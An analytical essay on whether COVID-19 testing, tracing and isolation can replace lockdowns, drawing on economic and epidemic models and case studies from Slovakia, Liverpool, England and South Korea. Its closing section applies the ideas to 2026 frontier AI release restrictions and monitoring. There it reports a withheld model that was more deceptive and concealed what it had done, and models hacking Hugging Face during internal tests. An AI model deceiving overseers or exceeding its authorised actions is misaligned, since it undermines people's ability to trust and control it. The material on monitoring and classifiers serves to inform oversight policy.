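Piguillem and Shi also found that testing could replace lockdown almost completely. Their model differs from the French one in several ways. Infected people at first have no symptoms but can pass on the virus, and those who develop symptoms isolate. Health workers test only at random and make some errors. People also become more careful voluntarily. Piguillem and Shi estimated from Italian mobile phone data that people reduced their movements by almost 25% as soon as they knew about the virus, and by about another 11% when there were 1,000 deaths a day.

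They searched for the policy that best balances economic output and lives, and found two types: suppression, which is meant to eliminate the virus, and mitigation, which slows it until the population reaches herd immunity. The table compares lockdown alone with the best combination of lockdown and testing. The rows with testing are for a government that dislikes large swings in output.

| Policy | Strongest lockdown | Duration | Average share tested per day | Deaths |
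|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression, lockdown only | 61% | 80 days | none | 18,000 |
| Suppression with testing | 17% | 18 days | 63% | 23,000 |
| Mitigation, lockdown only | 18% | 128 days | none | 275,000 |
| Mitigation with testing | none | 362 days | 8% | 266,000 |
| Testing while waiting for a vaccine, expected in two years | none | 1,016 days | 13% | 29,000 |

Testing is much cheaper than the lockdown it replaces. With suppression, testing costs 1.1% of a year's output, compared with around 13% for the 80-day lockdown. With mitigation, it costs 1.3%, compared with around 4% for the lockdown. The suppression results depend on assuming that the virus disappears for good once fewer than one person is infected, which would be wrong if travellers brought it back.

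In the first four rows of the table, testing replaces lockdown but, unlike in the French results, leaves the number of deaths roughly unchanged. The government uses almost all the benefit of testing to restore output. Intensive testing keeps deaths low without any lockdown, as in the French optimum, only in the last row, where the government has a reason to wait. The cost then rises to 6.9% of a year's output. Replacing a restriction and reducing harm are separate aims, and a planner can use better detection for either.

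The Italian government could not have followed these policies at the time. Piguillem and Shi point out that mitigation with testing needs about 12 million tests a day in the first month and 4.8 million a day after that, while Italy barely reached one million. One million random tests a day would find about 1.7% of infected people per day. If testing replaced lockdown at the French rate, that would lower the necessary lockdown only from 70% to 66%.

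Berger, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing and reopening in an SEIR model*, studied a smaller testing programme with US data. If everyone took a test every two weeks and those who tested positive went into quarantine, the country could reopen enough to more than halve the loss of output, while deaths stayed below the forecast for existing policy. Testing every two weeks corresponds to a λ of about 0.07, for which the French formula gives a lockdown of 53% instead of 70%. If the cost of a lockdown rises with the square of its size, this reduces the daily cost by about 40%, so the two models roughly agree. The programme would still take over 20 million tests a day in the United States.

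Berger and colleagues also compared ways to spend a fixed testing budget. Cheap tests that miss some infections but are used often did better than perfect tests that are expensive and used less often. The detection rate is roughly the frequency of testing multiplied by the chance that a test detects an infection. If a hypothetical test detects only 70% of infections but costs a tenth as much as a perfect one, the same budget buys ten times as many tests and finds roughly seven times as many cases.

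Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, whose planner also weighs lost output against deaths, come to a different conclusion. In their model, the best lockdown covers almost half of the population after a month and lasts just under four months, and they describe testing, tracing and quarantine as complementary to lockdown, not as a replacement for it. Piguillem and Shi report that random testing is never worthwhile in a numerical example by these three economists, and they attribute part of the disagreement to a limit on testing capacity. The planner in the example cannot test fast enough to reach the whole population within a year, which limits random testing to about 0.3% of people per day. According to the French formula, testing at that rate would reduce the necessary lockdown by less than one percentage point. The two pairs of results are compatible if random testing is nearly useless at low rates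 but very effective at high ones.

In the formula for R, testing and lockdown are substitutes, since the more cases health workers catch, the less a given lockdown lowers R. But they can be complementary in cost, because the formula for tracing shows that a lockdown can make detection cheaper by reducing the number of infected people. The government may then want to use both at once. Pollinger (2021) calculated the best way to eliminate the virus in Italy with such a combination. With the number of infections and the quality of detection on 10 May 2020, the policy would have cost 11% of a year's output. Efficient digital contact tracing would have reduced this to 0.4%. The best policy in that model still includes social distancing, but the distancing becomes weaker as the number of infected people falls.

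The models agree more closely on antibody tests. Alvarez and colleagues value these tests at 2% of a year's output because they let recovered people return to work. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown* (Lippi, Alvarez and Argente, 2020), the best lockdown ended sooner and more abruptly without the tests, since a longer one would have kept more and more immune people at home for no benefit. Berger and colleagues found antibody tests much less effective than tests for current infection. This fits the French result that antibody tests save money but few lives.

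A country that cannot yet test on the necessary scale may need a lockdown first. Melosi and Rottner (2021) modelled contact tracing with a limited supply of tests. In their model, tracing alone can stop the virus if testing capacity is large enough, because health workers can use the tests to follow chains of infection. If capacity is too small, a moderate, well-timed lockdown keeps the testing system working while the government expands it. The lockdown is then temporary, and its length depends on how quickly testing capacity grows.

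## When testing fails to replace lockdown

Testing can replace lockdown completely in the French model if health workers find about 30% of undetected infected people each day. That result assumes that tests and isolation are perfect and that there are enough staff for any number of cases. It also assumes that people behave the same way however much testing there is, and that the government always knows how many people are infected. Relaxing one of these assumptions may only make testing more expensive, while relaxing another can make a lockdown unavoidable.

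### Infections that testing cannot find

Some infected people never test positive while they are infectious. They may refuse tests, or never have the symptoms that would lead anyone to test them. The undetectable share u is the fraction of infections that health workers cannot find however much effort they spend. An infected person whom they can find spends an average of 1/(λ + γ) days among others. An undetectable one spends 1/γ days, as if there were no testing. Early in the epidemic, the reproduction number is therefore

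R = (1 − δ)β[(1 − u)/(λ + γ) + u/γ]

A higher detection rate λ shrinks only the first term in the brackets, so R can't fall below (1 − δ)R0u however high λ becomes. Without a lockdown, testing can therefore hold R at 1 only if u is less than 1/R0, which is 0.30 for France. The table gives the formula's results for the French values.

| Undetectable share (u) | Detection rate λ needed without lockdown | Average wait for detection | Lockdown needed if λ = 0.25 | Lockdown needed if detection is instant |
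|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 3.3 days | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.2 days | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 27 hours | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.74 | 14 hours | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | impossible | – | 0.55 | 0.39 |

The required effort rises slowly at first and then very steeply. With u = 0.1, health workers have to find people one and a half times as fast as when everyone is detectable, and with u = 0.2 almost three times as fast. Just below the threshold, at u = 0.30, they would have to find every detectable person within an hour of becoming infectious. Above it, the government needs some lockdown even if it has unlimited tests. If it keeps λ at 0.25, close to the optimum in the French model, an undetectable share of 0.2 triples the necessary lockdown from 12% to 36%. (AI use that monitoring cannot see would set the same kind of limit.)

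The value of u in the formula depends on how much undetectable people transmit, so simply counting them can mislead. Suppose 40% of infected people were undetectable, but each infected only half as many others as a detectable person would without testing. They would account for 25% of transmission, so u would be 0.25, just below the French threshold. Using their share of infections would give 0.4, well above it.

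Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) found the same threshold in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*. They asked when a government can stop an outbreak by isolating people as soon as they have symptoms. Isolation can't prevent transmission before or without symptoms, so this transmission has to make up less than 1/R0 of the total. For SARS they estimated at most 11%, far below the threshold of one third for an R0 of 3. For influenza they estimated 30% to 50%, which makes isolating people with symptoms much less promising.

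Like influenza, COVID-19 often spread from people without symptoms. Johansson, Quandelacy and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Transmission From People Without COVID-19 Symptoms*, estimated that people without symptoms at the time caused 59% of transmission. With the French R0 of 3.3, even if everyone were perfectly isolated at the first symptom, a lockdown would still have to cut the remaining transmission by 49% to stop the epidemic from growing. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* contrasts this with SARS, in which people could develop symptoms before they became infectious, so doctors had a chance to isolate them before they infected anyone. People with COVID-19 became infectious before they developed symptoms, and finding them at that stage meant testing many people who were not infected.

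The threshold of 1/R0 is also optimistic, because it assumes that nothing else goes wrong. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, an early-pandemic review, describes a study that included delays and missed contacts. When R0 was above 2.5, tracing and isolation stopped transmission only if less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms. The hidden share of transmission can also change during an outbreak. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* finds that it probably rose in the first months of the pandemic, as countries became better at isolating people with obvious symptoms.

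Detection can miss many infections and still be worthwhile when R0 is close to 1. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulates bird flu spreading between people with an R0 of 1.1. In the simulations, 40% of infected people have no symptoms and health workers trace only 40% of contacts. Tracing and self-isolation still reduce the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10. By the formula above, testing would fail to control such a disease only if the undetectable share exceeded 91%.

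### People who do not isolate

Suppose isolation is imperfect, and people who test positive still cause a fraction f of the infections they would otherwise have caused from then on. In the equations, f has exactly the same effect as the undetectable share. If everyone is detectable but f is 10%, the required detection rate is again 0.45 per day. If f is above 30%, no detection rate is high enough.

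The two problems also add to each other. To replace lockdown completely, a government needs

(1 − u)(1 − f) > 1 − 1/R0

For France, the right-hand side is 0.70. If 20% of cases are undetectable and the leak is 15%, the left-hand side is 0.68, so testing alone fails. It could work if only one of these problems were present.

Surveys suggest that the leak was large. Smith, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK*, found that only about 43% of people with COVID-19 symptoms said they had fully isolated, and only 18% said they had asked for a test. If the other 57% had gone about as usual, then even with instant detection of every case, a lockdown would still have had to cut the remaining transmission by almost half. That estimate is too high, because many of them probably went out only briefly, and many had a cold instead of COVID-19. But a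 programme can't get close to stopping 70% of transmission if most people either don't get tested or don't isolate afterwards.

*What do countries need to do to implement effective ‘find, test, trace’*, an article from July 2020, argues that more tests have limited value without enough staff to trace and isolate cases, and that delays at any stage let the virus spread unnoticed. In *Containment of COVID-19*, which simulates individual people, containing the virus took between 0.7 and 9.1 daily tests per 1,000 people, depending on the other measures in place and the share of infections with few or no symptoms. For France this would be about 47,000 to 610,000 tests a day, far fewer than the 17 million for random testing. But if the efficacy of testing and tracing fell below 60%, infections could grow exponentially whatever the testing capacity.

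### More cases than tracers can handle

Contact tracing finds infected people with far fewer tests than random testing does. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* describes it as a compromise between isolating only known cases, which uses resources efficiently but often fails to stop an outbreak, and measures for the whole population, which usually work but are expensive. But every case takes staff time, because tracers have to interview the infected person, then find each contact and persuade them to stay at home.

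A small change to the French model shows what happens when staff run out. Suppose that health workers can isolate at most K newly found people per day. Once they reach that limit, and without a lockdown, the number of undetected infected people changes by

dI/dt = (β − γ)I − K

Here I is a number of people instead of a share. The first term grows with the epidemic and the second does not, so there is a tipping point at I = K/(β − γ), or about 3.3 times the daily capacity with the French values. With an invented capacity of 10,000 people per day, the tipping point is about 33,000 undetected infected people. Health workers can isolate people faster than new infections replace them only while the number is below this point. Once it is higher, infections grow and the same capacity covers a shrinking share of them.

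The government then loses control quickly. If 40,000 people are infected, the equation gives more than 90,000 a week later. The government could have stopped the growth on the first day by preventing 12% of contacts, but after that week it has to prevent 45%. Its health workers are still as good as they were when testing had completely replaced the lockdown.

*The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate* (Contreras, Dehning and colleagues, 2021) studies this tipping point in a more detailed model based on Germany. The model divides infected people into a hidden pool, whose members behave like everyone else, and a traced pool, whose members isolate. In the main scenario, 15% of infected people have no symptoms and 20% of the rest avoid tests, so testing people with symptoms can never find about 32% of infections. The scenario also assumes that people in isolation still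 cause a fifth of the infections they would otherwise cause, that health workers trace two thirds of the contacts of each known case, and that 15 infected people arrive from abroad every day.

With these values, testing alone can control the virus if the reproduction number in the hidden pool is at most about 1.4. The formula for imperfect detection and isolation gives the same limit. Adding contact tracing raises the limit to about 1.9, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.7, but even the top of that range is below 3.3, the reproduction number without any measures. Contreras and colleagues conclude that a government with a realistic tracing system still has to reduce the reproduction number by 25% to 55% through distancing, masks and better hygiene.

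They then limited the number of cases that tracers could handle and added about 4,000 infected travellers, most of them arriving within a week, as at the end of the summer holidays. Systems able to trace 718 and 470 new cases a day would have looked equally successful before the travellers arrived. The larger system absorbed the shock and eventually returned to its earlier level, while the smaller one collapsed and the epidemic grew out of control.

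Repeated small shocks can have the same effect. With the larger capacity, a single wave of about 3,300 infected travellers was harmless. When such waves came every six weeks, the second overwhelmed the tracers because cases were still high from the first. With three months between waves, the system handled the first two but failed at the third.

The collapse can also come long after the mistake that caused it. In another simulation, people increased their contacts slightly, which raised the reproduction number in the hidden pool from 1.8 to 2.0. Cases grew slowly for about 100 days, then reached the tracing limit and rose sharply, although nobody had changed their behaviour again. A government that looked only at the first three months might have decided that the relaxation was safe.

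Contreras and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin in both the number of cases and the reproduction number. Keeping cases that low may take more lockdown than the tracing system needs when it is working well. The margin is also hard to measure, because health workers can count only the infections they find. In the simulations, the reproduction number calculated from known cases rose and fell sharply for reasons that had little to do with people's behavior.

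### Frequent tests and accurate tests

The consequences of a test's errors depend on whether it misses the same people each time. If it misses one infected person in five at random, a second test finds most of those the first one missed. If it always misses the same fifth, repeating it doesn't help, and u is 0.2.

In *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening*, Larremore, Wilder and colleagues (2021) simulated how the amount of virus in an infected person rises and falls. They found that the effect of screening depended mostly on how often people took tests and how quickly they got the results, and only slightly on the sensitivity of the test. A laboratory test can detect about a hundredth of the amount of virus that a rapid test needs, but the amount grows so quickly at first that a rapid test can soon detect it too. Waiting for the laboratory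 result can easily take longer than the time gained by detecting the virus earlier.

In a simple model where everyone is equally infectious for seven and a half days and isolates after a positive result, a perfect weekly test with results after two days prevents about 29% of transmission. A rapid test taken every three days and read at once prevents about 71%, even if it misses one infection in five at random. That is just enough to replace lockdown in the French example, if everyone takes part.

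This result goes against the intuition that a government should first make its tests as accurate as possible. The Liverpool pilot in England led to a dispute over this point. *Performance of the Innova SARS-CoV-2 antigen rapid lateral flow test in the Liverpool asymptomatic testing pilot* (García-Fiñana, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared a rapid test with a laboratory test in people without symptoms, who took both. The rapid test detected only 40% of the infections that the laboratory test found, but 10 of the 11 with the most virus. Critics could cite the first figure and supporters the second. The second is more relevant to replacing lockdown, because people with more virus are probably more infectious, but with only 11 such cases the true share could be a good deal lower.

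False alarms matter more when the infection is rare. If France tested a quarter of its population every day and one in 1,000 uninfected people tested positive, there would be about 17,000 false alarms a day. With 0.5% of the population infected, testing would also find about 84,000 real cases a day, so most positive results would be correct. With 0.05% infected, it would find only about 8,400, and two out of three positive results would be wrong. Even then, if everyone with a false alarm isolated for ten days, only about 0.25% of the population would be at home unnecessarily at any one time. This would be far less disruptive than a lockdown, but people may stop isolating once they learn that most positive results are false.

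### People who become less careful

Many people avoid crowds when they are afraid of infection, and a good testing programme can make them less afraid. *Testing, Voluntary Social Distancing and the Spread of an Infection* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2020) models people who choose how much to socialise by weighing the benefits against the risk. Testing lowers the risk by removing infected people from circulation, so people meet more often, which spreads the virus.

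The second effect can be larger than the first, so that more testing leads to more infections. Acemoglu and colleagues found that infections don't always fall as testing increases, and that a government may do best to leave some of its testing capacity unused.

The formula for R shows how much lost caution would cancel out a testing programme. Suppose people have voluntarily cut their contacts by 25%, roughly the initial reduction that Piguillem and Shi estimated for Italy. If a new programme catches 25% of cases in time and everyone returns to normal because of it, R stays the same. If the programme catches 50% of cases, R falls by a third, instead of by half as it would if people stayed cautious.

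If a testing programme is meant to let people go out again, their return to normal is a benefit. But it is a mistake to count the same improvement in detection twice, once to justify lifting the lockdown and again to predict fewer deaths. A government also can't assume that testing will have the same effect after a lockdown as it did during one, because people will then have more contacts to resume.

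### Acting a little too late

An optimal schedule depends on the government acting on the right day. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when it doesn't. They used the SIR model to study a government that can intervene only for a limited time and wants the lowest possible peak of infections. The best policy first holds the number of infected people constant and then stops transmission completely for the rest of the period. Simpler policies, such as one constant restriction throughout, come close to the same result.

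All of these policies are fragile. Morris and colleagues found that small errors in timing caused a large increase in the peak. Starting too late did more harm than starting too early, because infections grow exponentially during the delay, while an early start wastes some of the limited time available for intervention. They therefore recommend strong, early and, if possible, sustained measures, even though these look wasteful in a model where the government makes no mistakes.

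At the initial French growth rate of 35% a day, a one-week delay multiplies infections by about eight. The advice to wait until infections reach the hospital limit is therefore especially risky. If a French government followed it but reacted three days late, infections would rise to more than double the limit.

In *Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening*, Svoboda, Tkadlec and colleagues (2022) studied rules that a government could follow without knowing the true number of infections. The government locks down when the number of critically ill patients exceeds a trigger, and reopens once that number has stayed below the trigger for a fixed number of days. Svoboda and colleagues simulated a community of 20,000 people with 56 hospital beds and an R0 of 2.9. They compared triggers of 3 and 12 patients, and also compared a severe lockdown that prevents 92% of contacts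 with a moderate one that prevents 60%.

Patients outnumbered beds only when a high trigger was combined with a moderate lockdown. A government can therefore make up for a late start with a strict lockdown, or for a moderate lockdown with an early start. But once the lockdown is strict enough to bring R below 1, which here means preventing about 65% of contacts, making it stricter hardly lowers the peak, because most of the people who will be critically ill at the peak are already infected when the lockdown begins. The trigger still matters because it determines how many people are infected by then.

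Reopening too early can also let infections rise again. In runs with the severe lockdown and the high trigger, ten days below the trigger were not enough to eliminate the virus, so the same wave came back several times. With the low trigger, ten days were usually enough. Svoboda and colleagues found that a swift reaction always helped, but a harsh lockdown was worthwhile only if the country was patient about reopening and coordinated its measures with neighbouring countries.

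These results also apply to a government that has replaced its lockdown with testing, because it still needs a trigger for bringing the lockdown back. If testing fails slowly, as in the simulation where tracing collapsed after 100 days, a trigger based on the number of critically ill patients may come too late. The number of cases that tracers can't reach within a day or two would give an earlier warning.

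Baroness Hallett, chair of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, summarised the country's response as "too little, too late" in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. That report, from November 2025, cites modelling in which locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. The number deserves some caution, because people had already begun to stay at home before the lockdown and a model may not fully account for this. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how the report had presented its modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*.

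### Mass testing in Slovakia and Liverpool

Several countries tried to rely on testing during the pandemic, with very different results. Slovakia came closest to testing everyone at once. In late October and early November 2020, the government invited nearly all residents aged 10 to 65 to take a rapid test. It started with a pilot in four counties, held a national round a week later, and then tested again in the counties with the most infections. Health workers and volunteers, helped by the army, carried out more than 5 million tests in a country of about 5.5 million people.

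*The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia* (Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort et al., 2021) reports that the share of people who tested positive fell by 58% within a week in the 45 counties that had two rounds of testing after the pilot. Infections had been growing by about 4.4% a day before the campaign, and the share was about 70% lower than it would have been if that growth had continued.

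Testing was not the only cause of the fall in infections. The government had closed secondary schools and indoor restaurants, and people without a negative test result were supposed to stay at home. Everyone who tested positive had to isolate with their whole household. Pavelka and colleagues used a simulation to separate these effects, and found that the contact restrictions could explain the fall only when combined with the isolation of infected people and their households. The testing campaign therefore contributed, but its exact share is uncertain because there was no comparable region without testing.

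A single campaign also differs from the permanent testing in the French model. It lowers the number of infected people, but R returns to its earlier value when the campaign ends. At the earlier growth rate of 4.4% a day, infections would return to their original level about four weeks after a 70% reduction. Cases in Slovakia rose again, and the government tightened its restrictions in December. Mass testing gave the government time, which would have been more useful if it could have repeated the tests or traced the remaining cases.

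From 6 November 2020, Liverpool offered free, voluntary rapid tests to everyone in the city without symptoms, initially at centres run with the help of about 2,000 soldiers. Around a quarter of residents took one in the first month. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to take part, although they were more likely to be infected and so to spread the virus. Many of them worried about losing income if they had to isolate.

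Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions*, compared the Liverpool region with a combination of other English neighbourhoods where COVID-19 admissions had previously followed a similar trend. The region had 43% fewer admissions than the comparison areas in the first four weeks of testing. Over the whole period to 2 January 2021, with fewer testing centres, the difference was 25%.

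Isolation alone does not easily explain the first figure. If a quarter of the population took a test that found 40% of infections, one round would have found about 10% of infected people. Some people took several tests, and the tests found the most infectious people more reliably. But patients typically enter hospital a week or more after infection, so testing could hardly have changed early admissions. Other differences between Liverpool and the comparison areas may account for part of the effect. England was also under a national lockdown for almost all of the first four weeks, so the pilot can show that testing adds something to a lockdown but not whether testing can replace one.

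### England's Test and Trace

NHS Test and Trace, which started in May 2020, was a much larger attempt to keep England open. It had a budget of £37 billion over two years. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee concluded in *Test and Trace update* (2021) that the programme had not achieved its main aim of breaking chains of transmission and letting people return to a more normal life. After the programme started, England had two more national lockdowns, in November 2020 and January 2021.

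Contact tracing can still have a large effect per case, which an accident made it possible to measure. In late September 2020, a spreadsheet error delayed contact tracing for 15,841 people with COVID-19, about a fifth of all known cases at the time. Some areas lost many more cases than others, more or less by chance. Fetzer and Graeber (2021) compared these areas in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* and estimated that properly tracing a case reduced infections by 63% and deaths by 66% over the following six weeks, relative to the cases that the system had missed.

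The programme's smartphone app also seems to have helped. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) estimated that its warnings prevented between about 280,000 and 590,000 cases in England and Wales from October to December 2020, depending on the method. About 28% of the population regularly used the app. But an app can prevent several hundred thousand cases and still leave R above 1, and then the government needs other measures.

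The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on this system on 19 November 2026. The report covers testing, tracing and isolation in all four UK nations from January 2020 to June 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026). It traces many problems to the start of the pandemic. According to the summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the UK had a reliable test in January 2020 but too little coordinated laboratory capacity, and by March it had temporarily stopped widespread testing in the community. Policymakers therefore had little information about transmission and symptoms when the virus was spreading fastest, which made it harder to decide when to lock down.

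The Inquiry also found that people who had to isolate got too little financial and practical support, and that many could not easily use the apps. In the formula for R, the lack of support raises the leak from isolation and both problems can raise the undetectable share, so spending more on tests would not have solved either. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry*, the Inquiry's hearings also included evidence that officials had not taken spread without symptoms seriously enough. A system that mainly tests people with symptoms misses much of that spread.

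The report's nine recommendations include plans for local support, controls at borders and better collection of data. It also calls for a single test, trace and isolate system for the whole UK. The Association of Directors of Public Health, whose members lead public health work in local government, welcomed this in *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026), but wants a role in designing the system. The directors agree with the Inquiry that data collection and evaluation were weak, and add that poor access to current data made it very hard to monitor the effect of measures in their areas. They ask that the health service and local authorities routinely share data down to postcode level.

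This lack of evaluation is a serious gap for such an expensive programme. Nobody had planned a comparison, so the best evidence on whether tracing worked came from a spreadsheet error. If regions had started the programme at randomly assigned times, the government could have learned within a few months how much lockdown it was replacing.

### South Korea

South Korea had more success with the same basic approach. It had changed its laws after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, to let health officials use phone locations, card payments and security cameras to find contacts. Laboratories expanded testing within weeks of the first case. A large outbreak began in Daegu in February 2020 and peaked at about 900 new cases a day, but it was under control by the end of March.

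The work per case was still manageable at that point. *Contact Tracing during Coronavirus Disease Outbreak, South Korea, 2020* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2020) reports that officials followed 59,073 contacts of 5,706 infected people, or about ten each. Almost 12% of household contacts had the virus, compared with about 2% of other contacts. Even 2% was far higher than the rate in the general population.

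South Korea never closed all shops or ordered the whole population to stay at home, but it used other restrictions alongside testing. The government postponed the start of the school year, urged churches, gyms and bars to close for several weeks, and made travellers from abroad quarantine. Most people wore masks. By the end of 2020, fewer than 1,000 people had died of COVID-19 in a country of about 52 million. Because these measures ran at the same time, we can't tell from the low number of deaths how much tracing contributed.

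*Contact tracing efficiency, transmission heterogeneity, and accelerating COVID-19 epidemics* notes that only a few countries limited transmission without severe measures in their first outbreaks, and that others often needed business closures and home working to keep R below 1. *Evaluating the impact of test-trace-isolate for COVID-19 management and alternative strategies* likewise says that testing and tracing had contrasting results across countries. South Korea probably succeeded because it combined good tracing with a low number of cases from early on, which kept it well below the tipping point.

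South Korea's system also had a limit. When cases passed 1,000 a day in December 2020, the government banned private gatherings of five or more people in and around the capital. In early 2022 the much more contagious Omicron variant spread faster than officials could trace it. They gave up most contact tracing in February and reserved laboratory tests mainly for people at high risk, and in March the country recorded more than 600,000 new cases in a single day. By then most adults had been vaccinated, so losing control of infections was less dangerous than it would have been two years earlier.

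## Release restrictions and monitoring of frontier AI in 2026

In the French model, a government can set the lockdown to any strength between 0 and 1, but an AI developer has only a few levels of restriction. Nobody has measured what share of harmful attempts each level prevents, but the levels are clearly ranked by strictness, and OpenAI and Anthropic moved between most of them in 2026. Their decisions show when developers do and don't accept better monitoring as a reason to loosen a restriction.

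### From no release to open weights

The strictest release restriction is not to release a model at all. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. It was also more deceptive than earlier versions and did not tell people about some things it had or had not done (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). OpenAI does not seem to have set a condition for releasing it later. Instead, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

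Withholding a model prevents all misuse by customers but also denies them all of its benefits. It doesn't prevent accidents inside the company. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's internal tests (MacRumors, 2026). The restriction strength δ of "no release" is therefore 1 for misuse by customers but lower for harm that a model does on its own.

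The next setting is internal use only. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI slowed development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outsiders can't misuse a model restricted to internal use unless they steal it. The developer loses sales but can still use the model for its own work, including research on the next one.

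A developer can also release a model only to approved customers. On 26 June, OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview of GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government, which had security concerns. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, cites a report that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The company expected the preview to last a couple of weeks and to lead to a general release if all went well. It objected to making such a process permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including people who defend computer systems.

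Anthropic has kept Claude Mythos at this level for longer. It offers the model only to selected companies, including Apple, because a model that finds security flaws can also exploit them. To use Mythos, an attacker has to get into an approved company or take over one of its accounts, but defenders outside those companies go without it. Having few customers also makes monitoring easier, because the developer knows who the users are and has fewer to watch, and a lockdown makes contact tracing easier for much the same reason.

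Under a general release with some requests blocked, most people can use the model but not for everything. GPT-6 Astra has been at this level since 3 September. Users can have it review and patch code, but it refuses advanced tasks such as writing a program that proves a flaw exists by exploiting it, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities at first. (A milder version of this restriction sends suspicious requests to a weaker model, so that a user whom the filter flags by mistake still gets an answer.)

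The restrictions burden people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safety checks may slow or stop defensive security work, and sometimes long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. The restrictions also hurt OpenAI commercially because, according to Fortune (2026), it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A developer that decides whether its own monitoring is good enough to lift a restriction therefore has a financial interest in deciding that it is.

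Publishing a model's weights is the least restrictive way to release it. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests before an irreversible release, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. It published the model that August. Open weights give users the most freedom and let them keep their data on their own machines. The only protection against misuse is what the developer trained into the model, which a skilled user can remove with further training.

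### Cases where monitoring was the condition

If monitoring can replace a restriction, developers should be willing to say how good monitoring must be for the restriction to end. Anthropic came closest to this on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). These classifiers are programs that judge whether a request or an answer is likely to be harmful. Anthropic had found that they did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models require.

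This pause on release is separate from the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. The training delay is planned to end in January and does not affect the models that customers already use (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The release pause is supposed to end when the classifiers are good enough, however long that takes.

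Anthropic's reasoning also implies that classifiers that were sufficient for an earlier model may be inadequate for a more capable one, which can do more harm with each request they miss. South Korea had a similar problem when Omicron arrived and contact tracing that had worked for two years could no longer keep up. A developer that replaces a restriction with monitoring therefore has to make that decision again for the next model.

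Anthropic's condition is weak because Amodei's statement does not define the standard. It doesn't specify whether the classifiers have to catch 90% of serious attempts or 99.9%, or who will check. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether a pause ended because monitoring improved or because a competitor released something better. Commercial pressure may have been weak at first, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But one day's share price is little evidence of what a pause of several months would cost.

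From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra ran inside the company with tools, such as the ability to execute code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that many research tasks were still on hold on 18 August because they did not yet meet the new requirements. The company estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. That is a large amount for a developer of this size, but OpenAI accepted it to regain use of its model. On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had paused until the new safeguards were in place.

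Besides monitoring, OpenAI isolated its research systems from the internet, limited what each program could access and required stronger evidence that the model would behave as intended. Because it introduced all these safeguards together, nobody can say how much of the restored use was due to monitoring. Anthropic described a similar mix of measures, delaying full internal use of an unnamed frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its "monitoring and controls".

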